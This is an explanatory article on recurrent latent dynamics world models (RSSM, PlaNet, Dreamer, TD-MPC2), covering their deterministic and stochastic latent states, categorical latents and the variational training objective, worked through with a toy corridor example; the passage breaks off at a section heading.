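# Recurrent Latent Dynamics Models: How RSSM and Dreamer Learn from Sequences, and Why Long Rollouts Degrade

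## Learning to predict in a compact internal state

A recurrent latent dynamics model is a neural network that learns from recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards to predict what will follow from an agent's actions. It makes these predictions in a short vector of numbers instead of in images. Such models are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Trial and error in the real environment is slow, and with physical machines it is often expensive or dangerous. An agent with a good predictive model can do much of its practice inside the model. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which was introduced in an agent called PlaNet and then used in the first three Dreamer agents.

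Researchers call this kind of model, which learns to predict future states and rewards from actions, a world model. They use the term loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) notes that some also apply it to networks that encode regularities in their data but cannot be run forward as simulators. PlaNet and Dreamer contain world models in the stricter sense. Given a state and an action, the model returns the next state, and it can repeat this for any number of steps, although its predictions tend to get worse the further ahead it goes.

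### Partial observability, and a corridor

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the agent receives the complete state of its environment at every step, as a chess program does. An agent with a camera usually doesn't, because a single image doesn't show velocities or anything outside the frame. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner et al., 2019) tests PlaNet on several tasks, including one in which a cart can roll out of view while the agent still has to balance the pole on it.

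This situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state $s_t$, drawn from a distribution that depends on the previous state and action, $s_t \sim p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The agent receives only an observation $o_t \sim p(o_t \mid s_t)$ and a reward $r_t \sim p(r_t \mid s_t)$. The latest observation may not contain enough information to choose an action well, so the agent has to base its choice on the whole history of observations and actions.

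In a toy task, a robot walks down a corridor 100 steps long. At the first step, its camera shows a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. The lamp is never visible again. The corridor ends at two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 if the lamp was red, and the right door gives 1 if it was green. The wrong door gives nothing. At every step, a screen on the wall also shows the result of a new fair coin flip, which doesn't affect the reward.

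The lamp tests memory because no later image shows its colour. A robot that acts only on the current image earns 0.5 on average, while one that remembers the colour, which takes one bit of information, earns 1.

The coin tests how a model handles chance. There are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of flips, roughly $10^{30}$, and no model can predict which one will occur. A model can, however, assign heads and tails equal probability and generate sequences that look like coin flips. A model that outputs a single best guess does badly, because the picture with the smallest average squared error is a blend of heads and tails, which never appears on the screen.

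The length tests learning from delayed rewards, because the only reward comes 99 steps after the only observation that matters, and a training signal has to connect the two. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Schmidhuber listed this difficulty among the severe limits of his method and judged that long lags between actions and consequences made the standard training techniques impractical.

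Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. A model may store the lamp's colour perfectly but treat the coin as predictable, or learn the coin's statistics perfectly but lose the lamp's colour by step 20.

### Latent state, encoder, decoder and recurrent network

A latent state is the model's compact internal summary of the situation, inferred from what the agent has observed. It is called latent because the recorded data contain only images, actions and rewards, so the model must learn a useful summary without any examples of one. In the corridor, a sufficient summary would hold the robot's position, the lamp's colour and the face now on the screen. PlaNet's latent state has 230 numbers, compared with 12,288 for each camera image (64 by 64 pixels in three colours).

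Two networks link the state to the images. The encoder turns an observation into a probability distribution over latent states, from which the model draws one. The decoder produces an image from a latent state. Comparing this image with the recorded one gives a training signal. If the decoder cannot redraw the lamp, the state is missing information about it. After training, people mostly use the decoder to look at the model's predictions, and PlaNet does not use it at all when it chooses actions. Some world models have no decoder. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, an agent for board games and Atari games, whose model is useful for planning although it does not reproduce observations.

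An encoder that handles one image at a time cannot hold on to the lamp. Memory comes from a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of activations from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input and $f$ is the same function, with the same weights, at every step. Because $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on backwards, $h_t$ can in principle carry information from any earlier moment. PlaNet and DreamerV2 use a type of recurrent network called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It first computes a candidate for the new activations and then mixes the candidate with the old ones:

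$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W[\,r_t \odot h_{t-1},\ x_t\,]\big), \qquad h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $r_t$ and $u_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old activation enters the candidate, and the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the candidate replaces the old activation. Where the update gate is close to 0, the old value passes through almost unchanged, so a GRU can store information for a long time. However, the gate has to be very close to 0. A unit whose update gate stays at 0.01 keeps 37 per cent of its original value after 99 steps. At 0.1 it keeps about 0.003 per cent, which is too little to preserve the information about the lamp.

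### Filtering and open-loop rollouts

A trained model runs in two modes. In filtering, it updates its state with a new observation at every step. The term comes from signal processing, where the classic example is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements. Hafner and colleagues liken the RSSM to a non-linear Kalman filter. At each step, the model first forms the prior, a distribution over the new state that doesn't use the current image. It then forms the posterior, which takes the image into account.

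The model receives no observations during an open-loop rollout. It samples a state from its prior, applies the next action, and repeats. The Dreamer papers call this an imagined rollout and its number of steps the imagination horizon. *Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019), which introduced Dreamer, gives a typical example. The model filters the first 5 images of a recording it was not trained on, then predicts the next 45 steps from the actions alone. The decoder turns the predicted states into images for comparison with the real ones.

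Suppose an open-loop rollout in the corridor starts after step 5 and runs for 45 steps. The robot's position should match the recording, because walking involves no chance. Even a good model's coin flips will match only about half the time, so the right check is whether heads comes up about as often as tails. During filtering, each new image can correct a wrong position or coin face, but no image after the first can restore the lamp's colour if the model loses it. A model may therefore forget the colour while it is still receiving observations, before open-loop prediction begins.

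To train the prior, one needs a measure of how far it lies from the posterior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value.

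In the coin example, when the screen shows heads, the posterior is conditioned on the image and puts probability 1 on heads. If the prior gave heads 0.5, the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. A prior that gave heads 0.9 has a divergence of only 0.11 nats on heads but 2.30 on tails, so it averages 1.20 over fair flips. The average is lowest when the prior has the correct probabilities, so training that reduces the divergence pushes the prior towards them. Training cannot reduce the average below 0.69 as long as the posterior records the flip.

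A controller trained in a model that misrepresents randomness can fail in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a small controller inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. A "temperature" setting controlled the randomness of the model's samples. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was nearly deterministic and its monsters never fired. The controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model and 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps that random actions lasted. A controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The last figure is rough, because the spread between trials was around 550 steps, but it is still more than five times the score of the controller trained without fireballs.

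### Why the model predicts states and not pixels

The main argument against predicting the next image directly is the amount of computation it requires. To choose each action, PlaNet scores 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, keeps the best 100, and draws 1,000 new candidates similar to those, for ten rounds in total. This requires predicting 120,000 states. If each one required an image, PlaNet would have to generate about 1.5 billion pixel values per action. PlaNet generates no images while planning because a separate small network predicts the reward directly from the latent state. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the DreamerV2 paper, reports running 2,500 latent rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor.

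Predicting in a compact state may also help accuracy. The DreamerV2 paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that compact predictions accumulate less error than predicted images. This is plausible because a latent state need not get the texture of a wall right at every step. But compression can also lose details that matter. Ha and Schmidhuber's model did not always reproduce the correct number of monsters, although their controller still managed. In the corridor, a lamp that fills nine of 4,096 pixels contributes very little to the error between the real picture and the decoder's. If the encoder drops the lamp, the model cannot solve the task, however good its memory is.

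PlaNet uses these predictions to search for actions afresh at every step, as described above. The Dreamer agents instead train two further networks on imagined rollouts. The actor chooses an action from a latent state, and the critic estimates the reward that the actor will collect from that state onward. The critic is necessary because the rollouts are short. In DreamerV2 they last 15 steps, so a rollout that starts at step 50 of the corridor ends at step 65, with no door in sight and no reward received. The critic's estimate at step 65 accounts for the reward that would come later.

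### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

Two researchers published early versions of the idea in 1990, and neither cited the other's paper. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, which applies the same learning rule to real experience and to experience generated by a learned model. With 100 generated steps for each real one, Dyna usually found the shortest path through a small maze by its fourth trip, though the maze had few squares and the program always knew which one it was in. Schmidhuber instead considered agents whose current input is not enough to act on, and paired a recurrent model network with a recurrent controller. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber applied the approach to images, training an image compressor, a recurrent predictor and a tiny controller one after another.

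PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues first released later the same year, trained encoder and predictor together as an RSSM. It needed on average about 200 times less interaction with the environment than the model-free agents in its comparison, which learn without a predictive model. Dreamer (2019) kept the RSSM but replaced the search with an actor and a critic, and averaged 823 points across 20 control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet. DreamerV2 (2020) switched part of the state from continuous to categorical variables and became the first agent to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model. DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was also the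 first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*; the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and learned to obtain Minecraft diamonds from recorded play alone.

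## The deterministic and stochastic parts of the state

The RSSM's latent state has a deterministic part $h_t$, the activation vector of a recurrent network, and a stochastic part $z_t$, a sample that the model draws anew at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places memory in $h_t$ and uncertainty in $z_t$. In the corridor, $h_t$ would then hold the lamp's colour and $z_t$ the coin on the screen. This is a fair first approximation, but it omits that everything the model learns from the camera must enter through $z_t$.

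### The equations and the sizes

In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues define the model by six components. With $o_t$ for the observation, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{Prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
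\text{Reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{Continuation head:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Hats mark predictions. The sequence model $f$ is a GRU that takes the last stochastic state and the last action as input. A head is a small network that predicts one quantity from the state. The continuation flag $c_t$ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it has ended. Predicting it lets an imagined rollout stop collecting rewards when the episode ends, for example after the robot walks through a door. PlaNet has no continuation head. DreamerV2 has one that predicts a discount factor, which drops to zero at the end of an episode.

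The word "deterministic" describes the function $f$, which always returns the same $h_t$ for the same inputs. One of those inputs is a sample, so two rollouts that draw different values of $z_3$ will usually have different deterministic states from step 4 onwards. The deterministic state can therefore store the outcome of a chance event.

PlaNet's state has 200 GRU activations and 30 samples, each from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and standard deviation a network predicts. In DreamerV3's 200-million-parameter configuration, which Hafner and colleagues use for everything except two suites of control tasks, $h_t$ has 8,192 numbers. The stochastic state consists of categorical variables with 64 possible values each. DreamerV3 has the same number of these variables at every model size. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 in an agent that extends DreamerV3, and DreamerV2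 also uses 32. The model represents each variable as 64 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. With 32 variables, $z_t$ has 2,048 numbers and the whole state has 10,240.

That is nearly as many numbers as a 64-by-64 colour image contains, but the state is still much easier to predict than an image because the prior only has to predict 32 values and the GRU computes the rest. A GRU of this width would normally need about 67 million weights in each of its three recurrent matrices. DreamerV3 cuts this to about 8 million by splitting the units into 8 blocks of 1,024, with recurrent connections only within each block. The blocks exchange information through the GRU's input.

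### A step with the camera and a step without it

Suppose the robot is at step 6 of the corridor, the lamp was red, and the screen now shows heads. A well-trained model stores the position and the lamp's colour in $h_6$ and the coin face in $z_6$. The robot steps forward, and the model updates its state with the next image as follows.

1. The sequence model computes $h_7$ from $h_6$, $z_6$ and the action. The new vector records position 7 and a red lamp.
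2. The prior reads $h_7$ and gives heads and tails equal probability.
3. The camera delivers an image that shows tails. The posterior reads both $h_7$ and the image, puts almost all its probability on tails, and the model draws $z_7$ from it.
4. The decoder redraws the image from $h_7$ and $z_7$, the reward head predicts 0, and the continuation head predicts that the episode goes on.

An agent that is only acting in the corridor can skip the prior and the decoder.

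For an imagined step from 7 to 8, the sequence model computes $h_8$ exactly as before, and the prior again gives even odds. With no image available, the model draws $\hat z_8$ from the prior, say heads, and uses it in place of $z_8$ in the reward and continuation predictors and as an input to the sequence model at step 9. If the model starts many rollouts from the same $h_7$ and $z_7$, about half of them will show tails at step 8. The lamp should be red in all of them, because its colour is stored in $h_t$ and doesn't have to be sampled.

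An image corrects $z_t$ but leaves $h_t$ unchanged, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) notes about a small RSSM for a simulated lunar lander. If $h_7$ wrongly records position 5, the image can put the right position into $z_7$ at once, and the decoder and the actor can use it because they read both parts. But $h_7$ stays wrong, and $h_8$ will be right only if the GRU has learned to let $z_7$ overwrite its own count.

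### Why one part alone falls short

Take away $h_t$ first. The model now passes only a sample from step to step, and the sampling noise acts on everything the sample contains, including the lamp's colour. Say that each step flips the colour with probability 1 per cent. Two flips cancel, so the chance that the colour is right after $n$ steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.98^{\,n}\right)$$

After 100 steps, the model is right about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Reaching 99 per cent would require a flip rate of about one in ten thousand per step.

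An error rate of 1 per cent is realistic. DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable to keep the KL divergence from spiking, so a 64-class variable takes the wrong class 0.98 per cent of the time even when the network is completely certain. A model without $h_t$ could preserve the lamp's colour by storing it in several variables and taking a majority vote, but it would have to learn to do so. With Gaussian variables, it could shrink the variance of one component to zero. Hafner and colleagues note in the PlaNet paper that this solution exists but that the training procedure may not find it. The deterministic path can copy information without noise from the start, although a GRU can still lose the colour through its gates.

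If we remove $z_t$ instead, $h_7$ and an action determine exactly one next state, so every rollout from step 7 shows the same coin face, or a blend of the two. Longer training cannot fix this, because the model has no way to produce two different outcomes from the same state and action. A planner can also exploit the model's errors more easily, because if the model overrates a sequence of actions, it does so by the same amount every time the planner evaluates that sequence.

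### Why images must pass through the sample

In the equations, $o_t$ appears only in the posterior. Hafner and colleagues designed the model this way to prevent a deterministic shortcut from its input to its reconstruction.

If the sequence model also received the image, $h_7$ could contain tails directly, and the decoder could redraw the screen from $h_7$ alone. The stochastic state would add nothing, so the posterior and the prior could both settle on the same uninformative distribution, with a KL divergence of zero. Training would appear to go well, with sharp reconstructions and no divergence, but the prior would learn nothing about coins. The fault would show up only in an imagined rollout, where there is no image from which $h_t$ could get the coin's face.

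With the restriction in place, information about the coin can reach the decoder only through $z_7$. The posterior then differs from the prior whenever the screen shows something new, and the training objective pushes the prior towards the right odds. The lamp's colour must also pass through $z_t$, but only once. It appears in the first image, so $z_1$ must encode it, which adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. From step 2, $h_t$ can carry the colour without adding to the KL divergence, which compares only distributions over $z_t$.

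### Deep Kalman filters and VRNNs

Models that combine neural networks with random latent variables are older than PlaNet. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag introduced the deep Kalman filter in 2015. It has no deterministic path. Neural networks compute the mean and variance of the next Gaussian state from the current state and action:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\ \sigma^2(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

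This is the stochastic-only design, which has difficulty retaining information over many time steps. Later researchers, including Doerr and colleagues in 2018, worked on making such models more stable to train, which fits the view that the difficulty lies in optimisation rather than in what the equations can represent.

The variational recurrent neural network (VRNN), which Chung and colleagues published in 2015, has both a recurrent state and a sampled one. Unlike the RSSM, it feeds the observation into its recurrence along with the sample, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_t, o_t)$. An open-loop rollout has no real observations, so the VRNN has to generate one at every step and read it back in. Hafner and colleagues note that forward prediction therefore takes a lot of computation. With a VRNN, PlaNet's planner would have to generate images, which it avoids with the RSSM.

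| Design | Passes to the next step | Several futures from one state | Images needed in a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU only | $h$ | No | No |
| Deep Kalman filter | $z$ | Yes | No |
| VRNN | $h$, $z$ and the observation | Yes | Yes |
| RSSM | $h$ and $z$ | Yes | No |

Buesing and colleagues proposed a similar model in 2018, before the RSSM, for an agent that did not plan explicitly.

### PlaNet's test of the two parts

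To test whether both parts are needed, Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet with three models: the full RSSM, a GRU with no stochastic state, and a stochastic model with no GRU. They used six simulated control tasks with camera images as the only input, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, and catching a ball in a cup. They plotted medians over 5 random seeds and 10 test episodes.

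The RSSM performed best on the six tasks. Removing the deterministic part lowered its performance, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. The latter result is surprising because the simulator follows fixed equations of motion, so one might have expected memory to matter more than randomness.

Hafner and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tasks may look random to the agent, even though they are not, because the first image does not reveal the full starting state. Velocities are hidden, so the same first frame can lead to different second frames. Noise may also add a safety margin to planning. When every prediction contains some randomness, a sequence of actions that works only if the predictions are exactly right will often score badly, so the planner will tend to prefer sequences that tolerate small errors.

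We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, and the size of the gap is also uncertain because the main runs used ReLU activations, which have a sharp corner at zero. In an appendix, Hafner and colleagues report that ELU, a smooth alternative, improved both one-part models, while the RSSM did well with either. They show the curves for the stochastic-only model but not for the GRU, so it is unclear how much of the GRU's failure was due to ReLU. Deleting $z_t$ removes the randomness, but also the bottleneck through which images enter and the KL term that limits what gets through. The GRU-only agent may have failed as much because it lost that constraint as because it couldn't represent several possible futures.

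### From Gaussian to categorical variables

DreamerV2 kept the split between deterministic and stochastic state but replaced the 30 Gaussian variables with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. Their one-hot encodings form a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly 32 ones.

Sampling a class is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. DreamerV2 handles this with a straight-through estimator, which uses the sampled zeros and ones on the forward pass but computes gradients on the backward pass as though the output had been the vector of probabilities. This takes one line of code, which adds the probabilities to the sample and subtracts a copy of the probabilities through which no gradient flows. The estimate is biased, but it has low variance and takes little compute.

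Hafner and colleagues compared categorical and Gaussian variables on 55 Atari games. Categorical variables scored higher on 42 games and lower on 8, and the scores were within 5 per cent of each other on the remaining 5. The agent's average score, measured as a fraction of the human world record and capped at 1 for each game, was 0.25 with categorical variables and 0.19 with Gaussian ones.

"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" lists four hypotheses for why categorical latents worked better than Gaussian ones, while acknowledging that the reason is unknown. The most precise is that a categorical prior can fit the posteriors better. Suppose the model has to predict a coin toss. Before the coin lands, the prior has to cover both the posterior for heads and the posterior for tails. A categorical prior can do this exactly, because a mixture of categorical distributions is itself categorical.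 A Gaussian prior can't, because a mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian. If the model codes heads as $-1$ and tails as $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best single Gaussian prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Only about 29 per cent of its samples fall within three posterior standard deviations of either code, and the average KL divergence is 2.31 nats, against 0.69 for a categorical variable.

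The mismatch need not spoil the predictions. The decoder can learn to treat everything below zero as heads, and the sequence model can do the same at the next step, so a Gaussian RSSM can still predict a fair coin flip correctly. The mismatch does raise the KL term, which the model can lower only by making its posteriors less precise. If both posteriors widen to a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.80 nats, but about 2 per cent of samples then fall on the wrong side of zero and encode the wrong result.

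The other hypotheses are looser. A code with only 32 ones among 1,024 entries may generalise better. Categorical variables may be easier to optimise, because the straight-through estimator leaves out a factor that would otherwise scale the gradient and might make it explode or vanish. They may also suit the many abrupt changes in Atari games, such as when the player enters a new room or a defeated enemy disappears.

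Results from robot control, where motion is mostly smooth, suggest that the last of these is not a full explanation. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) introduces DC-MPC, an agent without a decoder, and compares different latent states in it. The agent learned from fewer interactions with discrete states than with continuous ones. Gaussian states, and mixtures of several Gaussians, sometimes beat a deterministic continuous state on locomotion and balancing tasks but did far worse on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. A mixture can also represent several outcomes, so that ability cannot be the whole advantage of discrete variables.

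The form of the code mattered too. DC-MPC represents each class as a point on a small grid, so neighbouring classes have similar codes. When Scannell and colleagues instead gave the dynamics network one-hot codes (all zeros except for a single one), as DreamerV2 does, the agent failed to learn. The failure is specific to their decoder-free set-up, since DreamerV3 learns control tasks with one-hot codes. But it does show that the advantage of categorical over Gaussian latents is a finding about particular agents, not a general law.

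### Is a deterministic latent state enough?

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a strong alternative to the RSSM in robot control, has no stochastic state. Its encoder turns the current observation into a latent vector $z$, and its dynamics network computes the next one, $z' = d(z, a)$, without sampling. It has no decoder. Training pushes the predicted $z'$ toward the encoder's output for the actual next observation, and other networks learn to predict the reward and the long-run return. The agent plans by searching over action sequences, as PlaNet does, and adds a learned estimate of the return beyond the end of each sequence.

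Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 continuous control tasks in four domains, with one set of hyperparameters and 3 seeds per task. It beat DreamerV3 in every domain, with about 5 million parameters against DreamerV3's 20 million. DreamerV3 was sometimes numerically unstable on tasks with a simulated dog and struggled to lift and stack objects. TD-MPC2 has no stochastic state, so its success seems to conflict with PlaNet's result, which suggested that an agent cannot learn without one.

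Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. In all but ten image-based tasks, TD-MPC2 received measurements of the robot's body and surroundings, so little was hidden and the current state almost entirely determined the next one. PlaNet had to infer motion from images. On the ten image tasks, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 performed about equally well. TD-MPC2 also has no memory of earlier observations, so it could not solve the corridor. Hansen and colleagues limit their claim. They credit DreamerV3 with strong results in Atari and Minecraft, where actions are discrete, and describe extending TD-MPC2 to such actions as an open problem.

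DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also differ in many ways besides randomness. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations and TD-MPC2 does not, and Scannell and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's weak scores on the harder control tasks to reconstruction. Whether to use a decoder and whether to use a stochastic state are separate choices. For example, *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder from a DreamerV3-style agent and keeps both $h_t$ and $z_t$.

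Evidence from cleaner tests, which change only the latent state and keep the rest of the agent fixed, favours sampling. In DC-MPC, a discrete state with sampled transitions learned faster than one with deterministic transitions, even when both were trained with a classification loss. Adding the sampled discrete state to TD-MPC2 also improved its performance. These environments are deterministic, so the gain cannot come from representing several possible futures. It more likely comes from training on slightly varied states, which makes the networks more tolerant of small prediction errors. Hafner and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping the posterior's entropy high in DreamerV2.

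When DC-MPC plans, though, it stops sampling and takes the probability-weighted average of the possible codes, because Scannell and colleagues regard randomness at that stage as unwanted. This works because neighbouring codes have similar meanings, so an average of two likely codes is usually a sensible state. For the coin, however, averaging would give a state halfway between heads and tails. A model can also average over many samples. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) copies one filtered DreamerV3 state into 500 rollouts and averages the predicted vectors at each step. PlaNet draws a single rollout per candidate and uses the computation to evaluate more candidates.

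Predicting the average outcome is harmless only when the possible outcomes lie close together. A ball that is equally likely to bounce left or right has the same average position as a ball that stops in the middle, but a robot waiting in the middle catches only the second ball. The same problem has come up in recent work on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the encoder's output for a future observation instead of the observation itself. The standard JEPA makes a single prediction, and *VJEPA* (2026) points out that this cannot represent uncertainty about the future state. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) adds that good decisions can depend on the shape of that uncertainty as well as its size. Both replace the single prediction with a distribution, as does *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), which names the RSSM's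 prior and posterior as the closest precedent for its own.

Sampling from a predicted distribution helps when the training data contain several outcomes for the same situation, but it does not help a model detect that a situation is unlike its training data. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) argues for predicting a distribution with the example of a deterministic model that has always seen the fridge on the robot's right. When the robot turns right in a new kitchen, the model predicts a fridge, although the fridge is on the left. But a model that fits a distribution to the same training kitchens would also put nearly all its probability on the right, so the example supports stochastic prediction less than it seems to.

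A deterministic latent state is good enough to beat DreamerV3 on fully observed control tasks, and sampling during training seems to help further. The case for a stochastic state is much stronger when the agent sees only part of the scene or the environment is truly random, but the comparisons with TD-MPC2 include hardly any such tasks. A model with a stochastic state may also fail to use it. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, adapted DreamerV3 to two-player games with hidden information and found analytically that its training objective can cause posterior collapse when the environment is random. The posterior then stops depending on the observation, so $z_t$ carries no information in the environments where it is most needed. The paper leaves this problem open.

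## The training objective: reconstructing observations and rewards

The RSSM learns all its components at once by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability it assigns to the recorded images, rewards and continuation flags. The bound contains reconstruction terms, which measure how well the latent state explains the recording, and a KL term, which measures how well the prior predicted that state. The image reconstruction term is contested. Several groups have trained Dreamer-style agents without it, and in some settings these agents do much better than the originals.

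### From the likelihood to the bound

A good model of the corridor gives a high probability to the images that the robot's camera recorded, given the actions that the robot took. For an RSSM, the logarithm of this probability is

$$\ln p(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) = \ln \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t\mid h_t)\,p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)\;dz_{1:T}$$

where each $h_t$ follows from the earlier samples and actions through the sequence model. The integral covers every sequence of stochastic states that could lie behind the images. It has no closed form, because neural networks sit inside it. With categorical variables the integral becomes a sum, but 32 variables of 32 classes have about $10^{48}$ combinations at a single step.

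Estimating the integral by drawing states from the prior and averaging the probability of the recorded images would not work in the corridor. A correct prior gives heads and tails even odds, so a draw matches all 100 recorded flips with probability $2^{-100}$. Almost every draw gives the recorded images a very low probability and adds almost nothing to the average.

The posterior wastes far fewer draws, because it takes the image as input and proposes states that fit it. Drawing from the posterior instead of the prior would distort the average, so each draw needs a correcting weight, its probability under the prior divided by its probability under the posterior:

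$$\ln p(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) = \ln\,\mathbb E_{q}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(z_t\mid h_t)}{q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)}\;p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)\right]$$

This is still exact as long as $q$ gives some probability to every state that the prior allows. Statisticians call a distribution used this way a proposal distribution.

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, the logarithm of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logarithms is 1.10. Moving the logarithm inside the average turns the product into a sum:

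$$\ln p(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big]\Big)$$

The KL divergence appears because it is defined as the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. The right-hand side is the variational bound, or evidence lower bound (ELBO). Hafner and colleagues train PlaNet on this bound, adjusting the weights of the model and the posterior together.

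### One step in numbers

Take a single step with one binary variable, and suppose the screen shows heads. The prior is (0.5, 0.5) and the posterior network outputs (0.9, 0.1). The KL term is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats}$$

Suppose the decoder gives the recorded picture probability 0.99 if the sample is heads and 0.01 if it is tails. The reconstruction term is then $0.9\ln 0.99+0.1\ln 0.01=-0.470$, and the bound is $-0.838$. This example is small enough that we can also compute the true log-probability, $\ln(0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01)=-0.693$, so the bound is 0.14 nats below the true value.

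That gap is the KL divergence from the network's posterior to the exact one. By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior is (0.99, 0.01). If the network learns to output those values, the KL term rises to 0.637, the reconstruction term improves to $-0.056$, and the bound equals the true value. So training can raise the bound while the KL term grows, as long as the reconstruction term improves by more.

Over a whole sequence, the gap rarely closes completely because the exact posterior at step 1 would also use images from later steps. For example, a cart's speed can't be seen in the first frame but becomes obvious once the second arrives. PlaNet's posterior uses only past and present images because those are all an agent has when it acts, although Hafner and colleagues note that training could use the full sequence.

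### Rewards and continuation flags

Rewards and continuation flags enter the bound as further observations. The model predicts each of them from the same state, so the derivation goes through unchanged and the reconstruction part becomes

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)\big]$$

The continuation term is a binary classification loss. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the episode continuing, its loss is 0.01 nats when the episode continues and 4.6 nats when it ends.

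The posterior does not receive the reward as an input. The bound still holds because it holds for any $q$. However, a state can contain information about a reward only if past images and actions contain it. The reward term trains the encoder and the sequence model to keep that information.

In the corridor, only the reward term depends on remembering the lamp. A model that forgets the colour at step 2 can still reconstruct every later camera image. Its error appears at the door, where its best guess for the reward is 0.5. With PlaNet's reward model, a Gaussian of variance 1, this error adds $\tfrac12\times0.5^2=0.125$ nats to the loss. The irrelevant coin flips add about 69 nats to the KL term over the same 100 steps if the posterior records them.

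Hafner and colleagues give a second derivation in the first Dreamer paper, based on the information bottleneck. They look for compact states that are as informative as possible about images and rewards while extracting as little as possible from each new observation. This leads to the same terms, with an adjustable weight on the KL term. They argue that the KL penalty encourages the model to reconstruct images from information it has already extracted, and so to learn long-term dependencies. This is a good argument for the robot's position, which helps to predict every later image. It does not apply to the lamp's colour, because remembering the colour does not reduce the penalty when no later image shows it.

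### One update on a chunk of sequence

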